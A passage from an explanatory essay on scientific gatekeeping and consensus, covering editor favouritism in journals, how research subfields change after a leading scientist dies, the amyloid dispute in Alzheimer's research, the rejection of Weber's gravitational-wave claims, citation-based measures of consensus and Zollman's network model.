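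Ductor and Visser also disputed the citation result. They compared each department's periods with and without a board member and found that colleagues' papers were cited about equally often in both. This supports neither the idea that editors discover good papers that others overlook nor the idea that they lower their standards for colleagues. However, papers that board members wrote alone received about 23 per cent fewer citations if they appeared while the author was on the board. A department's share of papers among the 10 per cent most cited also fell, from about 15 to 13.4 per cent.

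They say that the original study instead compared the editor's colleagues with unconnected authors. This seems only partly right, at least for the 2012 draft, which reports adjusting for each university's usual citations in each journal. The two teams studied different periods and defined a connection differently, and nobody has reconciled their citation results.

Ductor and Visser conclude that board members exploit their position when they publish alone. This is probably true of some, though the evidence doesn't rule out more innocent explanations. A busy board member may write weaker papers, or may send minor ones to the journal she knows best. Excluding short articles and editorials made no difference, but Ductor and Visser had no data on rejected papers. Carrell et al. obtained files from the *Journal of Human Resources* that do include rejections, and found that an editor's colleagues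 had a modest advantage there.

If board members benefit most, journals could bar them from publishing in the journals they serve, as Ductor and Visser suggest. Some people would then refuse to join a board, but the rule might also discourage others from joining several. Angus Deaton, a Nobel laureate, has proposed term limits so that no single point of view dominates. The *American Economic Review* tried a milder approach in 2022, when its incoming editor invited everyone who had submitted a paper in the previous five years to nominate new board members.

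### Two business journals

Some journals outside economics do name the editor who handled each article. Retraction Watch's *‘Elite cohort’ of biz school scholars and editors scratch each others’ backs* describes a 2025 preprint in which Vitali Mindel and Raffaele Ciriello studied two of them, both leading business journals. Of the 1,585 articles that the two journals published from 2010 to 2024, 783 had at least one author from a group of 54 people, who made up 2.4 per cent of all authors. Each of the 54 had published at least ten articles there.

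Mindel and Ciriello then examined nearly 1,000 pairings of these authors with the editors who had handled their work. At least half had a potential conflict of interest, such as a joint paper. In about 40 per cent, the two had accepted each other's articles.

Marc Gruber, the outgoing editor of the *Academy of Management Journal*, called the preprint a "deliberate quest to identify some wrongdoing". He said it should have given more attention to journals' conflict-of-interest rules, and that his own journal has a clear, formal policy. This is a fair request, although a policy does not prove that editors follow it. Kris Byron, who edits the *Academy of Management Review*, found the results "especially concerning".

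A bigger problem is that Mindel and Ciriello started with the most prolific authors. Journals recruit editors from their most frequent contributors, so the 54 authors would have had many ties to editors even if every decision had been fair. A better test would compare them with equally able authors who had published less, and include papers the editors rejected. The finding that articles with a potential conflict received fewer citations is harder to dismiss. Brogaard and colleagues found the opposite for editors' colleagues in economics.

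Byron also pointed out that authors who think a journal is "rigged" will stop submitting to it. If enough of them did, insiders would fill more of its pages even if the editor were fair.

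## Do dominant scientists keep newcomers out?

Dominant scientists probably do keep newcomers out, though often without actively blocking them. After leading life scientists died, outsiders published more in those scientists' research areas, and many of the extra papers were highly cited. Very few of the dead scientists had recently held a post that let them reject grants or papers, so many of the outsiders had probably stayed away by choice. In Alzheimer's research, by contrast, dissenters say that supporters of one theory blocked them. Their evidence is mostly testimony, and the drugs based on the theory have a modest benefit at best.

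### What happens when a star dies

Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die and a new generation grows up with it. Researchers found little support for the idea that established scientists are slower to accept revolutionary theories. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) later asked the more modest question of whether everyday research in a small area changes after its leading figure dies.

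They started with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5 per cent of the profession, who had unusually large grants, many citations or patents, a major early-career award or membership of a national academy. Of these "stars", 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still publishing or holding grants. Their median age at death was 61, and 41 per cent died suddenly.

The economists then defined small subfields around each star's recent work. They took every paper from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, the position that life scientists reserve for the head of the laboratory. Software from the US National Library of Medicine found other papers with similar keywords, titles and abstracts. It did not use citations or co-authorship, so a subfield could include the star's rivals and strangers as well as friends. For example, it found 72 papers similar to a 1998 paper on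 yeast from the laboratory of Ira Herskowitz, a biologist in San Francisco. The process produced 3,076 subfields, and half the pairs of subfields belonging to the same star had no papers in common.

For comparison, they built 31,142 subfields in the same way around papers by stars who were still alive. Each control paper came from the same journal and year as a dead star's paper and had a similar number of authors and citations. The two stars were also within five years of each other in age. Herskowitz's yeast paper had ten controls, including one on hepatitis C. Before the deaths, the two groups of subfields had followed similar trends.

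In simplified form, they estimated

papers per year = exp(a + b × after death + c × after death × star died + subfield + subfield age + calendar year)

Control subfields get an imaginary date of death, so *b* measures any change in both groups around that time. The effect of losing the star is *c*, which corresponds to a change of e^c − 1. The counts leave out the star's own papers, so they cannot fall just because the star has stopped writing.

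Papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7 per cent, and papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Both changes grew over the following years. NIH grants followed much the same pattern. Former co-authors had written only about 11 per cent of the papers, so for every 100 papers, the subfield lost around two of theirs and gained nearly eight from other people. The subfield's total output rose by an estimated 5.2 per cent, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the true change could be zero.

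These are changes relative to the control subfields. In the raw averages, activity in both groups peaked about two years before the death and then declined. The 8.6 per cent "rise" in non-collaborators' papers means that their output declined more slowly where the star had died.

### Who moved in

The extra papers were disproportionately good ones, at least by citations. The table ranks papers against all biomedical papers from the same year:

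| Long-run citation rank | Change in papers by non-collaborators |
| --- | --- |
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 per cent | +38% |

The first three figures could easily be chance, but the other three are statistically solid.

The growth came mainly from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, rather than from the star's nearest competitors. The team found this by measuring how much of each author's earlier work belonged to the subfield. Most of these newcomers were established scientists from other areas, not beginners.

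The newcomers worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on other literature. The number of papers that cited nothing from the subfield rose by about 14 per cent, while the number that did cite it did not increase. They also drew more on recent work. But they did not overturn what researchers in the subfield believed. "It's not a revolution," Pierre Azoulay said in the American Economic Association's *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019).

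Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. For older stars it was small and uncertain, which fits poorly with the popular reading of Planck, in which an ageing generation holds back everyone else. Perhaps the oldest stars had already lost much of their influence.

### Deterrence without blocking

Few of the stars held posts that would have let them block newcomers directly, as editors at the leading economics journals could in principle do. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 had sat on an NIH grant panel, and another three had edited a journal. Leaving these six out hardly changed the results, so direct blocking from such posts cannot explain them. A star can also recommend rejection as an anonymous referee, but the study had no records of that.

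Azoulay and his co-authors think that outsiders were mostly deterred by the star's eminence. An outsider with a different approach may look at a subfield where a famous scientist has settled the questions and methods, and decide that getting a hearing would be too hard. If so, the death of a bigger star should let in more outsiders. The team divided the subfields by the star's eminence, and then took those of the more highly cited stars and divided them by the strength of the group left behind:

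| Subfields divided by | Change in lower group | Change in higher group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Star's NIH funding | +1% | +18% |
| Star's citations | +4% | +13% |
| Star's publications | +6% | +12% |
| How closely related the subfield's papers were | +22% | +7% |
| How tightly knit its co-author network was | +14% | +7% |
| Editorials written by the star's collaborators | +16% | +9% |
| Collaborators on NIH panels | +14% | −8% |
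| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | +19% | +9% |

Outsiders entered a field more when its star had been more eminent, and less when the star's surviving collaborators were close-knit or controlled funding and journals. The team thinks the last three rows suggest that collaborators can keep newcomers out of a field after the star is gone.

The evidence for these explanations is much weaker than the evidence for the main effect. Azoulay and colleagues call the comparisons correlations, because subfields with very eminent stars differ from others in many ways. The gaps for publications and editorials are small enough to be due to chance, and the differences between more and less coherent subfields (fourth and fifth rows) were not statistically significant either. The large gap for NIH panels is also uncertain. Only 1,552 of the 16,890 subfields were in the higher group, and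 that group's true figure could plausibly lie anywhere from −23 to +11 per cent.

The measures of collaborators' power are also indirect. Lists of journal editors were not available for those decades, so the team counted editorials and comments instead. It also counted panel posts held in the five years before the star's death, but collaborators who held those posts may not have had any power afterwards.

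Even if eminence does deter people, this may not be objectionable gatekeeping, because outsiders might stay away for reasons other than fear of an unfair hearing. A sensible researcher might avoid a topic because the best laboratory in the world is likely to make the discoveries first. A well-funded star's death may also free up grant money for others working on the topic, which would help explain why funding produced such a clear gap.

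### More science, or different science?

The newcomers did not publish more papers in total or win more NIH grants. Their extra work in the star's subfield at least partly replaced work they would have done elsewhere. So the study found that the deaths changed the direction of research, but found no evidence that they increased the total amount.

The new direction might still have been better. The newcomers' papers attracted many citations, and the biggest influx came where the star's own group had been losing momentum. But to call this a net gain, we would need to know what the newcomers would have discovered in the fields they left and what the star would have gone on to do.

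In an earlier version, an NBER working paper, Azoulay and colleagues concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long". In the published article, they draw no policy conclusion, partly because gatekeeping might help a field when it is new. They also warn against applying the result outside the life sciences, especially to fields where research needs very expensive equipment or people mostly work alone.

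### The amyloid hypothesis

Scientists do allege direct blocking in Alzheimer's research. According to the amyloid hypothesis, the disease begins when a protein fragment called beta-amyloid builds up in the brain and forms plaques, so removing it should help. The best evidence for this comes from rare inherited mutations that raise amyloid levels and cause Alzheimer's before age 65. But early-onset disease accounts for only about 5 per cent of cases, and pathologists have found plaques in old people who died without dementia.

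In 2019 the science journalist Sharon Begley interviewed more than two dozen scientists who had worked on explanations for Alzheimer's other than amyloid. She concluded in STAT, a health news site, that the field's most influential researchers had "systematically thwarted alternative approaches", a charge The Free Press later took up. She thought they sincerely believed that concentrating on amyloid was the quickest way to a drug.

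Some of her interviewees described direct pressure. Rachael Neve, who had helped discover one of the mutations, said that an NIH official told her to collaborate with amyloid researchers if she wanted more grants from his institute. George Perry said a friend on an NIH panel told him that his application had failed because he opposed the amyloid hypothesis.

Ruth Itzhaki, who found a herpes virus in the brains of people who had died with Alzheimer's, had documents showing how reviewers judged her work. In 2004 she applied to the Alzheimer's Association for a fellowship intended for unconventional research. One of the four reviewers gave her top marks, but another called the role of infections "a fringe topic", and she did not get the fellowship. Nearly half a dozen journals had turned down her original 1991 paper, and a later reviewer held it against her that few of her papers had appeared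 in leading journals, so a rejection by a journal can also hurt a scientist in later reviews.

Other stories sound more like the deterrence that Azoulay and colleagues describe. When Malú Tansey gave a talk in 2002 about inflammation in the brain, a senior colleague told her that inflammation had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. She later concentrated on Parkinson's disease, although she kept two grants for her Alzheimer's work. A junior researcher in Nikolaos Robakis's laboratory left for a safer topic after seeing an NIH panel score Robakis's proposals too low to discuss.

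These accounts deserve some weight, particularly because people working on several unrelated topics described similar treatment. But Begley had set out to interview dissenters, and Perry's account is second-hand. Even Itzhaki's documents show reviewers who found her idea implausible, and rejecting implausible ideas is part of their job. NIH committees also turn down most applications, so a fair system would still disappoint many critics of amyloid. We need a comparison between amyloid proposals and equally good proposals on other topics, which Begley did not have.

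The defenders replied that they had backed the best science with too little money. Paul Aisen, a leading amyloid researcher, told Begley that it was their responsibility to pick the most promising studies, and he rejected the idea that more openness would have sped up progress. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, another prominent supporter, also blamed low NIH funding and denied any deliberate attempt to suppress alternatives, but he said he had no doubt that broader research would have left the field more advanced. That is a significant concession from him, though it concerns the range of research the field pursued, not whether anyone blocked a rival.

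Companies also had good reasons to choose amyloid. Yassine (2026), in *Have We Misunderstood Amyloid?*, points out that the inherited mutations implicated it, that it made an attractive drug target, and that brain scans eventually let researchers measure whether a drug had removed it. He questions whether companies moved too quickly from the inherited disease to the much more common late-onset kind.

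Piller later reported, in *How Decades Of Research Misconduct Stalled An Alzheimer's Cure*, that a whistleblower had led him in 2021 to a major case of apparent misconduct in dementia research. Faked results could have kept a weak idea funded. But faking results is a separate problem from gatekeeping, and it would not undermine the genetic evidence.

### How much do the antibodies help?

When Begley wrote, every drug that targeted amyloid had failed. Since then, regulators in the US and elsewhere have approved two antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain, lecanemab and donanemab. A third, aducanumab, reached the market, but its maker later withdrew it.

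The benefit is small. NICE, the body that advises the NHS on which treatments to pay for, estimates that the drugs delay the move from mild to moderate disease by four to six months, according to Newswav's *NHS watchdog to review evidence on two pioneering Alzheimer’s drugs*. That might matter a good deal to a patient, but it is far from the cure the theory's supporters had hoped for.

In April 2026, Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins* reviewed 17 trials with 20,342 participants and reached a harsher conclusion. It found that these antibodies had a "trivial" effect on thinking and dementia severity after 18 months. On tests of memory and thinking, the difference was 0.11 standard deviations, which would put the average treated patient ahead of about 54 per cent of those on placebo. Brain swelling occurred in 119 of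 every 1,000 treated patients, compared with 12 of every 1,000 on placebo, though many of those affected had no symptoms from it. The reviewers recommended that future research focus on other mechanisms.

Many Alzheimer's researchers objected to the averaging. Only two of the 17 trials tested drugs that are still available, and 12 tested drugs that had missed their main goal, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Cochrane Review of Anti-Amyloid Alzheimer's Drug Trials Draws Sharp Criticism From Field* (2026). In *UK Dementia Research Institute responds to Cochrane review suggesting anti-amyloid Alzheimer’s drugs*, Andrews collected replies from the institute's scientists. Bart De Strooper complained that the review "turns therapeutic progress into statistical noise". John Hardy argued that only the successful drugs remove amyloid.

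This objection is strong against the claim that removing amyloid does not help, because several of the pooled drugs had hardly removed any. It does less to show that the benefit is large. The psychiatrist Robert Howard told journalists that even in individual trials the gains were generally about 2 per cent of the range of the tests, and De Strooper himself calls the benefit of the newer drugs "modest yet real".

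De Strooper and Hardy have consulted for Eisai and Eli Lilly. Paul Morgan, who declared no conflicts, was more sympathetic to the review and thought removing amyloid was not enough on its own. That doesn't show that money changed anyone's mind, since companies are likely to consult people who already believe in their drugs.

In July, Snyder, Tampi and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Cochrane review has serious flaws*, urged Cochrane's editors to consider a formal response or a correction to its press materials. The 37 signatories include Selkoe and Aisen, as one might expect, but also Tansey, who evidently believes both that the field neglected other ideas and that the review treated the amyloid drugs unfairly.

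### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The NHS does not yet pay for either drug. NICE rejected both in June 2025 because of their small benefits, high cost and lack of long-term evidence. Appeal panels then upheld several of the manufacturers' complaints, and Alzheimer Europe's *NICE to reconsider lecanemab and donanemab following successful appeals* (2026) reports that NICE agreed to reconsider them. By late July, Eisai was negotiating a price, while Lilly had not yet accepted NICE's assumptions, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer’s drugs* (2026).

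Supporters of the hypothesis can still argue that doctors give the antibodies too late, after amyloid has done its damage. The TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 3 trial is testing treatment before symptoms appear, and was still under way in September, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026). A clear success would justify the field's persistence with amyloid but not its neglect of alternatives.

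Researchers also disagree about whether to diagnose Alzheimer's in people who have plaques or tangles in the brain but no symptoms. Schwitzer (2026) summarises the dispute in *“The Alzheimer’s wars” over a controversial new definition for the disease*. If amyloid becomes part of the definition, supporters of rival theories will find it harder to argue that the disease has some other cause.

The most promising current alternative targets tau, the protein that forms the tangles. In July 2026, Biogen presented new trial results for its tau drug, diranersen. *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer’s drugs* (Bell, 2026) called them the clearest evidence yet that such drugs might improve cognition, but it was unclear why higher doses had not worked better. *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline* (Volpe, 2026) reports that by November, patients on the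 best dose had declined 38 per cent less over 96 weeks than those who had started on placebo. The difference was 1.09 points on an 18-point scale.

These are interim results from a mid-stage trial, and such effects often shrink in larger trials. If this effect holds up, it will strengthen the complaint that the field neglected good alternatives. But we still won't know how much sooner a tau drug would have arrived if reviewers in the 1990s had been more open to the idea, because drugs aimed at other targets, including tau, had also failed many times before this trial.

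## How do small groups of specialists settle a controversy?

Small groups of specialists settle a controversy partly by gathering evidence and partly by agreeing whose evidence to trust. In the best-studied case, physicists took about six years to reject Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. They were almost certainly right, but they stopped answering him once they had made up their minds. A field that is wrong may also ignore its critics, as dissenters in Alzheimer's research say theirs did, so an outsider can learn little about who is right from the silence alone.

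### The core set and the experimenter's regress

Harry Collins, a British sociologist who began fieldwork among gravitational-wave physicists in 1972, uses the term "core set" for the few specialists who take a direct part in settling a scientific dispute. Everyone else, including most other physicists, learns the outcome from them. Members of a core set may be rivals with little in common except the dispute, whereas members of an invisible college exchange drafts and news.

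Collins argued that repeating an experiment cannot by itself settle whether a disputed phenomenon is real. *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* (Collins, 2018) explains that a delicate experiment takes skill that nobody can fully write down, so the only reliable way to tell whether someone did it properly is to look at the result. That doesn't work when the right result is in dispute, a problem Collins called the experimenter's regress. Physicists can't know whether a detector works without knowing whether there are waves to detect, and they need a working detector to find that out.

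Many experiments avoid this problem. Collins also followed a scientist who found it very difficult to build a type of gas laser, despite having experience and expert contacts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*. But he always knew whether he had succeeded, because everyone agreed that a working laser could vaporise concrete. Nobody had such a test for a gravitational-wave detector in 1969.

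### Weber's claim

Gravitational waves are ripples in space predicted by Einstein's general theory of relativity. Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, tried to detect them with aluminium cylinders weighing more than a tonne, fitted with very sensitive sensors. A passing wave should make the metal ring slightly. Heat and vibration also do this, so Weber used two cylinders about 1,000 km apart, one in Maryland and one at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, and looked for moments when the signals from both jumped at the same time.

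Some of these coincidences happen by chance. He could estimate how many by comparing the two recordings with a time delay between them, so that any signal they share no longer lines up. In one later analysis he expected 62 chance coincidences and reported an excess of three standard deviations. One standard deviation for such a count is about √62, or 8, so he must have found roughly 24 more than expected.

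In 1969 Weber announced that he had found gravitational waves. *The Search for Gravitational Waves* gives his rate as one event per day. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, says this was about 1,000 times the rate physicists expected from Einstein's theory. The events also seemed to peak every 24 hours, when his detectors were best placed to pick up waves from the centre of the galaxy, which initially made his claim more credible. But gravitational waves pass straight through the Earth, so the peak should have come every 12 hours. The 24-hour pattern later disappeared.

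### From doubt to rejection

About ten groups tried and failed to repeat Weber's result, according to *The Past, Present and Future of the Resonant-Mass Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2010). *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016) describes several of the attempts. At Bell Laboratories, Tyson saw no events in three months with a detector more sensitive than Weber's. Drever's group in Glasgow found that short pulses were too rare to account for Weber's signals. At IBM, Richard Garwin and James Levine built a bar much like Weber's. It picked up a single pulse in six months, which *Gravitation radiation observations* (2017) attributes to noise. Groups in Moscow, Rochester and Munich also failed to confirm the claim.

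At first, these failures were less decisive than they sound, because no replication exactly copied Weber's experiment. Tyson's detector was tuned to 710 hertz and Weber's bars to about 1,660. A cautious experimenter could conclude only that either there were no waves or he lacked the skill to find them. Collins (1981), in *Son of Seven Sexes*, credits Garwin with ending this hesitation. Garwin was the first to say in print, without hedging, that the waves were not there, and this seemed to prompt others to do the same. Collins argues that the negative results would not have discredited the claim without a determined effort by certain scientists to get everyone to agree which experiments were competent.

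Weber had to choose a threshold for how big a jump had to be before it counted. In addition to Garwin's failed replication, he and Levine used a computer simulation to show that adjusting the threshold to get the best result could produce a signal from pure noise. An excess of two standard deviations has about a 2 per cent chance of appearing in a single test of noise, but a 37 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 20 independent tests. Tests of different thresholds on the same data are not independent, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 2 per cent.

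Weber had made other mistakes. He admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences between his detectors. He also reported coincidences between data that two detectors had recorded four hours apart. This was particularly damaging because no passing wave could have caused them, so his methods could evidently produce a signal where there was none. By 1975 almost everyone in the field agreed that he had not detected gravitational waves.

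### Did the evidence settle it?

Allan Franklin, a physicist and philosopher at the University of Colorado, thinks that ordinary scientific reasoning settled the matter. His main argument concerns calibration. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their own bars and detected them, which showed that the bars could register a signal. Neither they nor Weber could detect the pulses using Weber's preferred method of analysis. The critics also exchanged data and computer programs to check one another's results, and they found no waves even when they applied Weber's method to their own recordings.

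Weber answered that real gravitational waves might come in longer pulses, which his method was better at detecting. Drever had looked for longer pulses and found none. Weber had also suggested that a wave might release energy stored in the metal, which would make the bars more sensitive than anyone thought. Drever's group tested this by injecting pulses too weak to see, and in two months none of them became visible.

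Collins (1985), in *Changing Order*, argues that calibration need not have ended the dispute. He thinks Weber could have held out longer by refusing the test and denying that an artificial pulse affects a bar in the same way as a gravitational wave. He also says that Franklin misreads him, since he never claimed that the critics were irrational or that replication was impossible. Franklin concedes that the case is unusual, and that in most experiments it is obvious whether the calibration signal is a good substitute for the real one.

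Collins is right that logic never forced Weber to give in, but the regress weakens as independent failures accumulate. Suppose a physicist gives Weber an even chance of being right and thinks that any one replication would miss real waves 40 per cent of the time. After one failure, the chance that Weber is right falls to 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 29 per cent, which still leaves room for argument. After six independent failures, it falls to 0.4⁶ ÷ (1 + 0.4⁶), or about 0.4 per cent.

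If all six experiments had the same flaw, however, they would count as only one failure, and the chance would still be 29 per cent. It therefore mattered a great deal that the critics tried Weber's own method, which removed the most obvious flaw their experiments might have shared. *Is scientific knowledge socially constructed?* applies similar reasoning to another well-known case and concludes that the "constructed" fact was the most probable of the available theories, given the evidence.

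Franklin therefore better explains why specialists rejected Weber's claim. Collins helps explain the timing, since several groups had negative results before anyone was willing to reject the claim outright. It is harder to say how much Garwin's bluntness mattered. Evidence against Weber was accumulating anyway, and we cannot know whether the consensus would have come later without Garwin.

### What happened to Weber

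A controversy reaches closure when the field stops treating the question as open, which rarely requires everyone to agree. According to *Relativistic Lighthouses* (2014), Collins thinks the core group must be able to reach a consensus even if some outsiders still regard the matter as unsettled, while Franklin thinks Weber's remaining supporters were irrational to hold out.

Weber went on defending himself in refereed journals. In a 1976 paper, he and his colleagues answered the accusation about thresholds by showing that the excess appeared at every threshold they reported. A year later, in a letter to *Nature*, he described his precautions against bias, which included withdrawing from the data processing in 1972. Collins found that, apart from Weber himself, only one paper cited each of these, and wrote that as far as their impact went, they "might just as well not have been written". Franklin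 later searched an updated database and found seven citations by 1981, none of them very positive, but nobody had tried to answer the new defence.

But Weber kept his funding for gravitational-wave research and continued to publish. Most of his later work on the subject appeared in conference proceedings without peer review. Franklin doesn't know whether journals rejected his papers or he stopped submitting them.

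Physicists also still took him seriously on other subjects. In 1984 he claimed that a sapphire crystal small enough to hold in one hand could detect neutrinos, particles that hardly interact with matter. The best-known detector of the time needed 100,000 gallons of cleaning fluid. Several physicists published theoretical objections, and two others, Franson and Jacobs, built an experiment to test the claim. The effect should have been obvious in a single run, but they did not find it.

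Franklin speculates that colleagues treated Weber's later work fairly gently because he had founded the field. Tyson, one of the first to contradict him, co-wrote a 1978 review that said none of the current research would be happening without Weber's pioneering experiments. *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (2016) notes that the American Astronomical Society now gives an annual award for instrumentation in his name. So Weber kept his career after the controversy closed, even though he lost his audience for one claim. A junior dissenter without his record might have fared much worse.

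### The detection announced in 2016

On 11 February 2016, physicists announced the first confirmed detection of gravitational waves, made the previous September. They had used laser interferometers, which compare the lengths of two arms at right angles. These instruments could detect a change of one ten-thousandth of a proton's diameter in the length of a 4 km arm.

The detection confirmed that the waves exist, which the physicists who rejected Weber's results had generally already accepted, but it did not vindicate Weber. *Terrestrial Laser Interferometers* (2021) reports that interferometers far more sensitive than any bar have never detected events of the size he claimed. The 1975 verdict has therefore held up under a test that nobody could have run at the time, which supports Franklin's view.

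Collins was convinced within three days that the 2015 signal was "the real thing". But he still thinks a sociologist should explain, without appealing to the claim's truth, why physicists accepted it after rejecting about half a dozen earlier claims from detectors more sensitive than Weber's. He calls this methodological relativism. It is a sensible rule for a sociologist, because "they believed it because it was true" tends to end the inquiry. It is less useful to someone deciding whether to trust a small field, who needs to know whether its verdicts are right.

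Collins also expects the experimenter's regress to matter less from now on. Physicists can judge a new detector by whether it finds the gravitational waves they already accept, much as they could judge a laser by whether it could vaporize concrete.

### Measuring consensus from citations

Collins spent decades among the physicists he studied. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), the sociologists Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman proposed a much quicker way to tell when a field has reached closure. They assumed that scientists mostly cite papers they agree with. A divided field should therefore contain camps that mostly cite their own members, and these divisions should fade as consensus forms.

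adams and Light (2015), in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes*, describe the steps. Researchers search a database for papers on the question, for example by combining words for sunlight with words for cancer. They map which papers cite which within a moving window of years, and an algorithm sorts the papers into clusters. They then calculate the network's modularity, which is the share of citations that stay inside a cluster minus the share we would expect by chance:

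Q = Σ [L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

Here m is the total number of citations, L_c is the number inside cluster c, and d_c is the number of citation links to or from papers in that cluster, counting links between two of its papers twice. With two clusters of equal size, half of the citations would stay inside a cluster by chance. Q is 0.5 if all citations stay inside a cluster and 0.05 if 55 per cent do. Because modularity also depends on the size of the network, the researchers divide Q by the logarithm of the number of papers. They treat a score that falls and stays low as a sign of consensus.

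One of Shwed and Bearman's cases was whether smoking causes cancer. The scores rose and fell for decades, a pattern Shwed and Bearman call cyclical, and had not yet settled when the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking came out in 1964. Contestation was surprisingly high in the 1970s, which interviews linked to scientists trying to develop a safer cigarette, according to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants. In climate research, by contrast, scientists had settled the main question of human causation by the early 1990s and moved on to narrower ones, according to The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history*.

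The smoking result may exaggerate the disagreement. People designing a safer cigarette could form a separate cluster because they work on a different topic, whatever they think about the link between smoking and cancer. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* found a related problem in HIV research, where modularity dropped sharply after two journals began labelling articles by discipline.

In *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012), Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark objected that Shwed and Bearman treated every citation as friendly, although scientists also cite papers to criticise them. Shwed and Bearman replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) that separating friendly from hostile citations would require expert judgement, which their method was meant to avoid.

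A bigger problem for small fields is that the method cannot distinguish dissenters who have changed their minds from dissenters whom everyone ignores. Suppose a group accounts for 1 per cent of the citations in a field, its members cite only one another, and nobody else cites them. Q is then only 1 − (0.99² + 0.01²), or about 0.02, which looks like consensus even though the two sides are completely separate. The method can detect closure, but adams and Light point out that closure does not mean the consensus is correct.

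### Justified and premature closure

Fields need to settle controversies because nobody can keep retesting everything, but settling them also makes mistakes harder to find. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* notes that once a claim counts as a fact, journals seldom publish tests that merely confirm it, and textbooks stop mentioning the alternatives.

A field seems justified in closing a controversy if it has tested the dissenters' best objections in ways that could have proved them right. Closure is premature if people stop arguing before anyone runs such tests, perhaps because each person relies on everyone else's confidence. By this standard, the rejection of Weber's claims holds up well. The weakest point in the case against him is that nobody checked his 1976 defence on thresholds. Franklin suggests that checking it might have required another physicist to reanalyse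 Weber's data. That would have been worth doing, though it is understandable that nobody volunteered after Weber's earlier errors.

Surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs is a more worrying case. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* traces the citations in 51 follow-up studies of patients who had the operation. Surgeons who believed in it cited one another heavily, while an article questioning whether it worked received only two citations. The review was written by sceptics, who describe a "feeding frenzy" of mutual citation. Still, studies in which every patient had the operation cannot establish how long those patients would have lived without it.

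Weber's 1976 paper and the sceptical surgical article were both largely ignored, so the two cases would look alike in citation counts. They differ because physicists had spent years looking for Weber's waves before they stopped listening to him.

Members of a core set can partly judge at the time whether closure is justified by asking whether the negative results are independent, whether anyone has tried the dissenters' own methods, and which objections remain unanswered. Noticing an assumption they all share is much harder, and in some formal models a closely connected community is especially likely to settle on the wrong answer too soon.

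Gravitational-wave physicists later tested themselves by having a few people secretly add fake signals to the interferometer data. The rest had to analyse the data without knowing whether any signal was real. Collins followed two of these exercises and found that the data alone were not decisive, because the physicists still had to agree on what the data meant. Even so, the exercises directly tested whether the group could recognise a signal, and they did not depend on real waves arriving.

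The physicists also kept looking for gravitational waves after they rejected Weber's claim to have found them. A search published in 1982 ran for 440 days and found only one event that was clearly not due to heat in the detector, and it apparently had a local cause. If the field had been wrong about Weber, the new detectors would probably have revealed the mistake. A wrong verdict can last much longer when settling the controversy also ends the funding for experiments that could overturn it.

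## What do models say about networks, diversity and funders in science?

In models, a research community can settle on the wrong answer even when everyone in it reasons well and shares all their results. The risk is serious mainly when the problem is hard and the community is small. In other models, a funder can shift a field's conclusions just by backing honest researchers whose methods already favour its view. Both could happen in real science. But experiments on groups of people give only mixed support to the claims about networks, and there is little evidence on how often either mechanism misleads a real field.

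### Zollman's model

In papers from 2007 and 2010, Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, studied how a field can stop testing a good idea too soon. He used a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) describes both of his versions of the model in detail.

Suppose doctors have to choose between two treatments. Everyone knows that A works half the time, but nobody knows that B works slightly more often. In each round, every doctor gives a batch of patients the treatment she thinks is better, and never tries the other just to learn about it. She counts how many patients recover, hears the results of the colleagues she is connected to, and revises her belief with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence.

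In the 2010 version, a doctor's belief about B is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which spreads probability over every success rate from 0 to 1. Its average is a/(a + b), and it behaves roughly like a record of *a* past successes and *b* past failures. After s successes in n trials, the belief becomes

Beta(a, b) → Beta(a + s, b + n − s)

A doctor who starts at Beta(3, 2) expects B to work 60 per cent of the time, so she tries it on ten patients. Only three recover, which moves her belief to Beta(6, 9). She now expects B to work 40 per cent of the time and goes back to A. Even if B really works 51 per cent of the time, about one in six batches of ten patients will produce three or fewer recoveries.

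She has two colleagues who also expect B to work 60 per cent of the time, but they have more experience, so their beliefs start at Beta(6, 4). If she tells them her results, their beliefs move to Beta(9, 11), with an average of 0.45, and they drop B as well. If they are not connected to her, they keep testing it.

The colleagues' own results may not be enough to keep B in use either. Suppose each of them treats ten patients and five recover. Based only on their own results, each would be at Beta(11, 9), with a mean of 0.55, and would continue with B. But if all three doctors share everything, the colleagues have seen 13 recoveries in 30 patients. They would then be at Beta(19, 21), with a mean of 0.475, and would stop using B.

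Once everyone has dropped B, the mistake is permanent, because treating patients with A produces no information about B. If B were instead worse than A and everyone used it, they would keep collecting results on B and eventually notice and correct the mistake.

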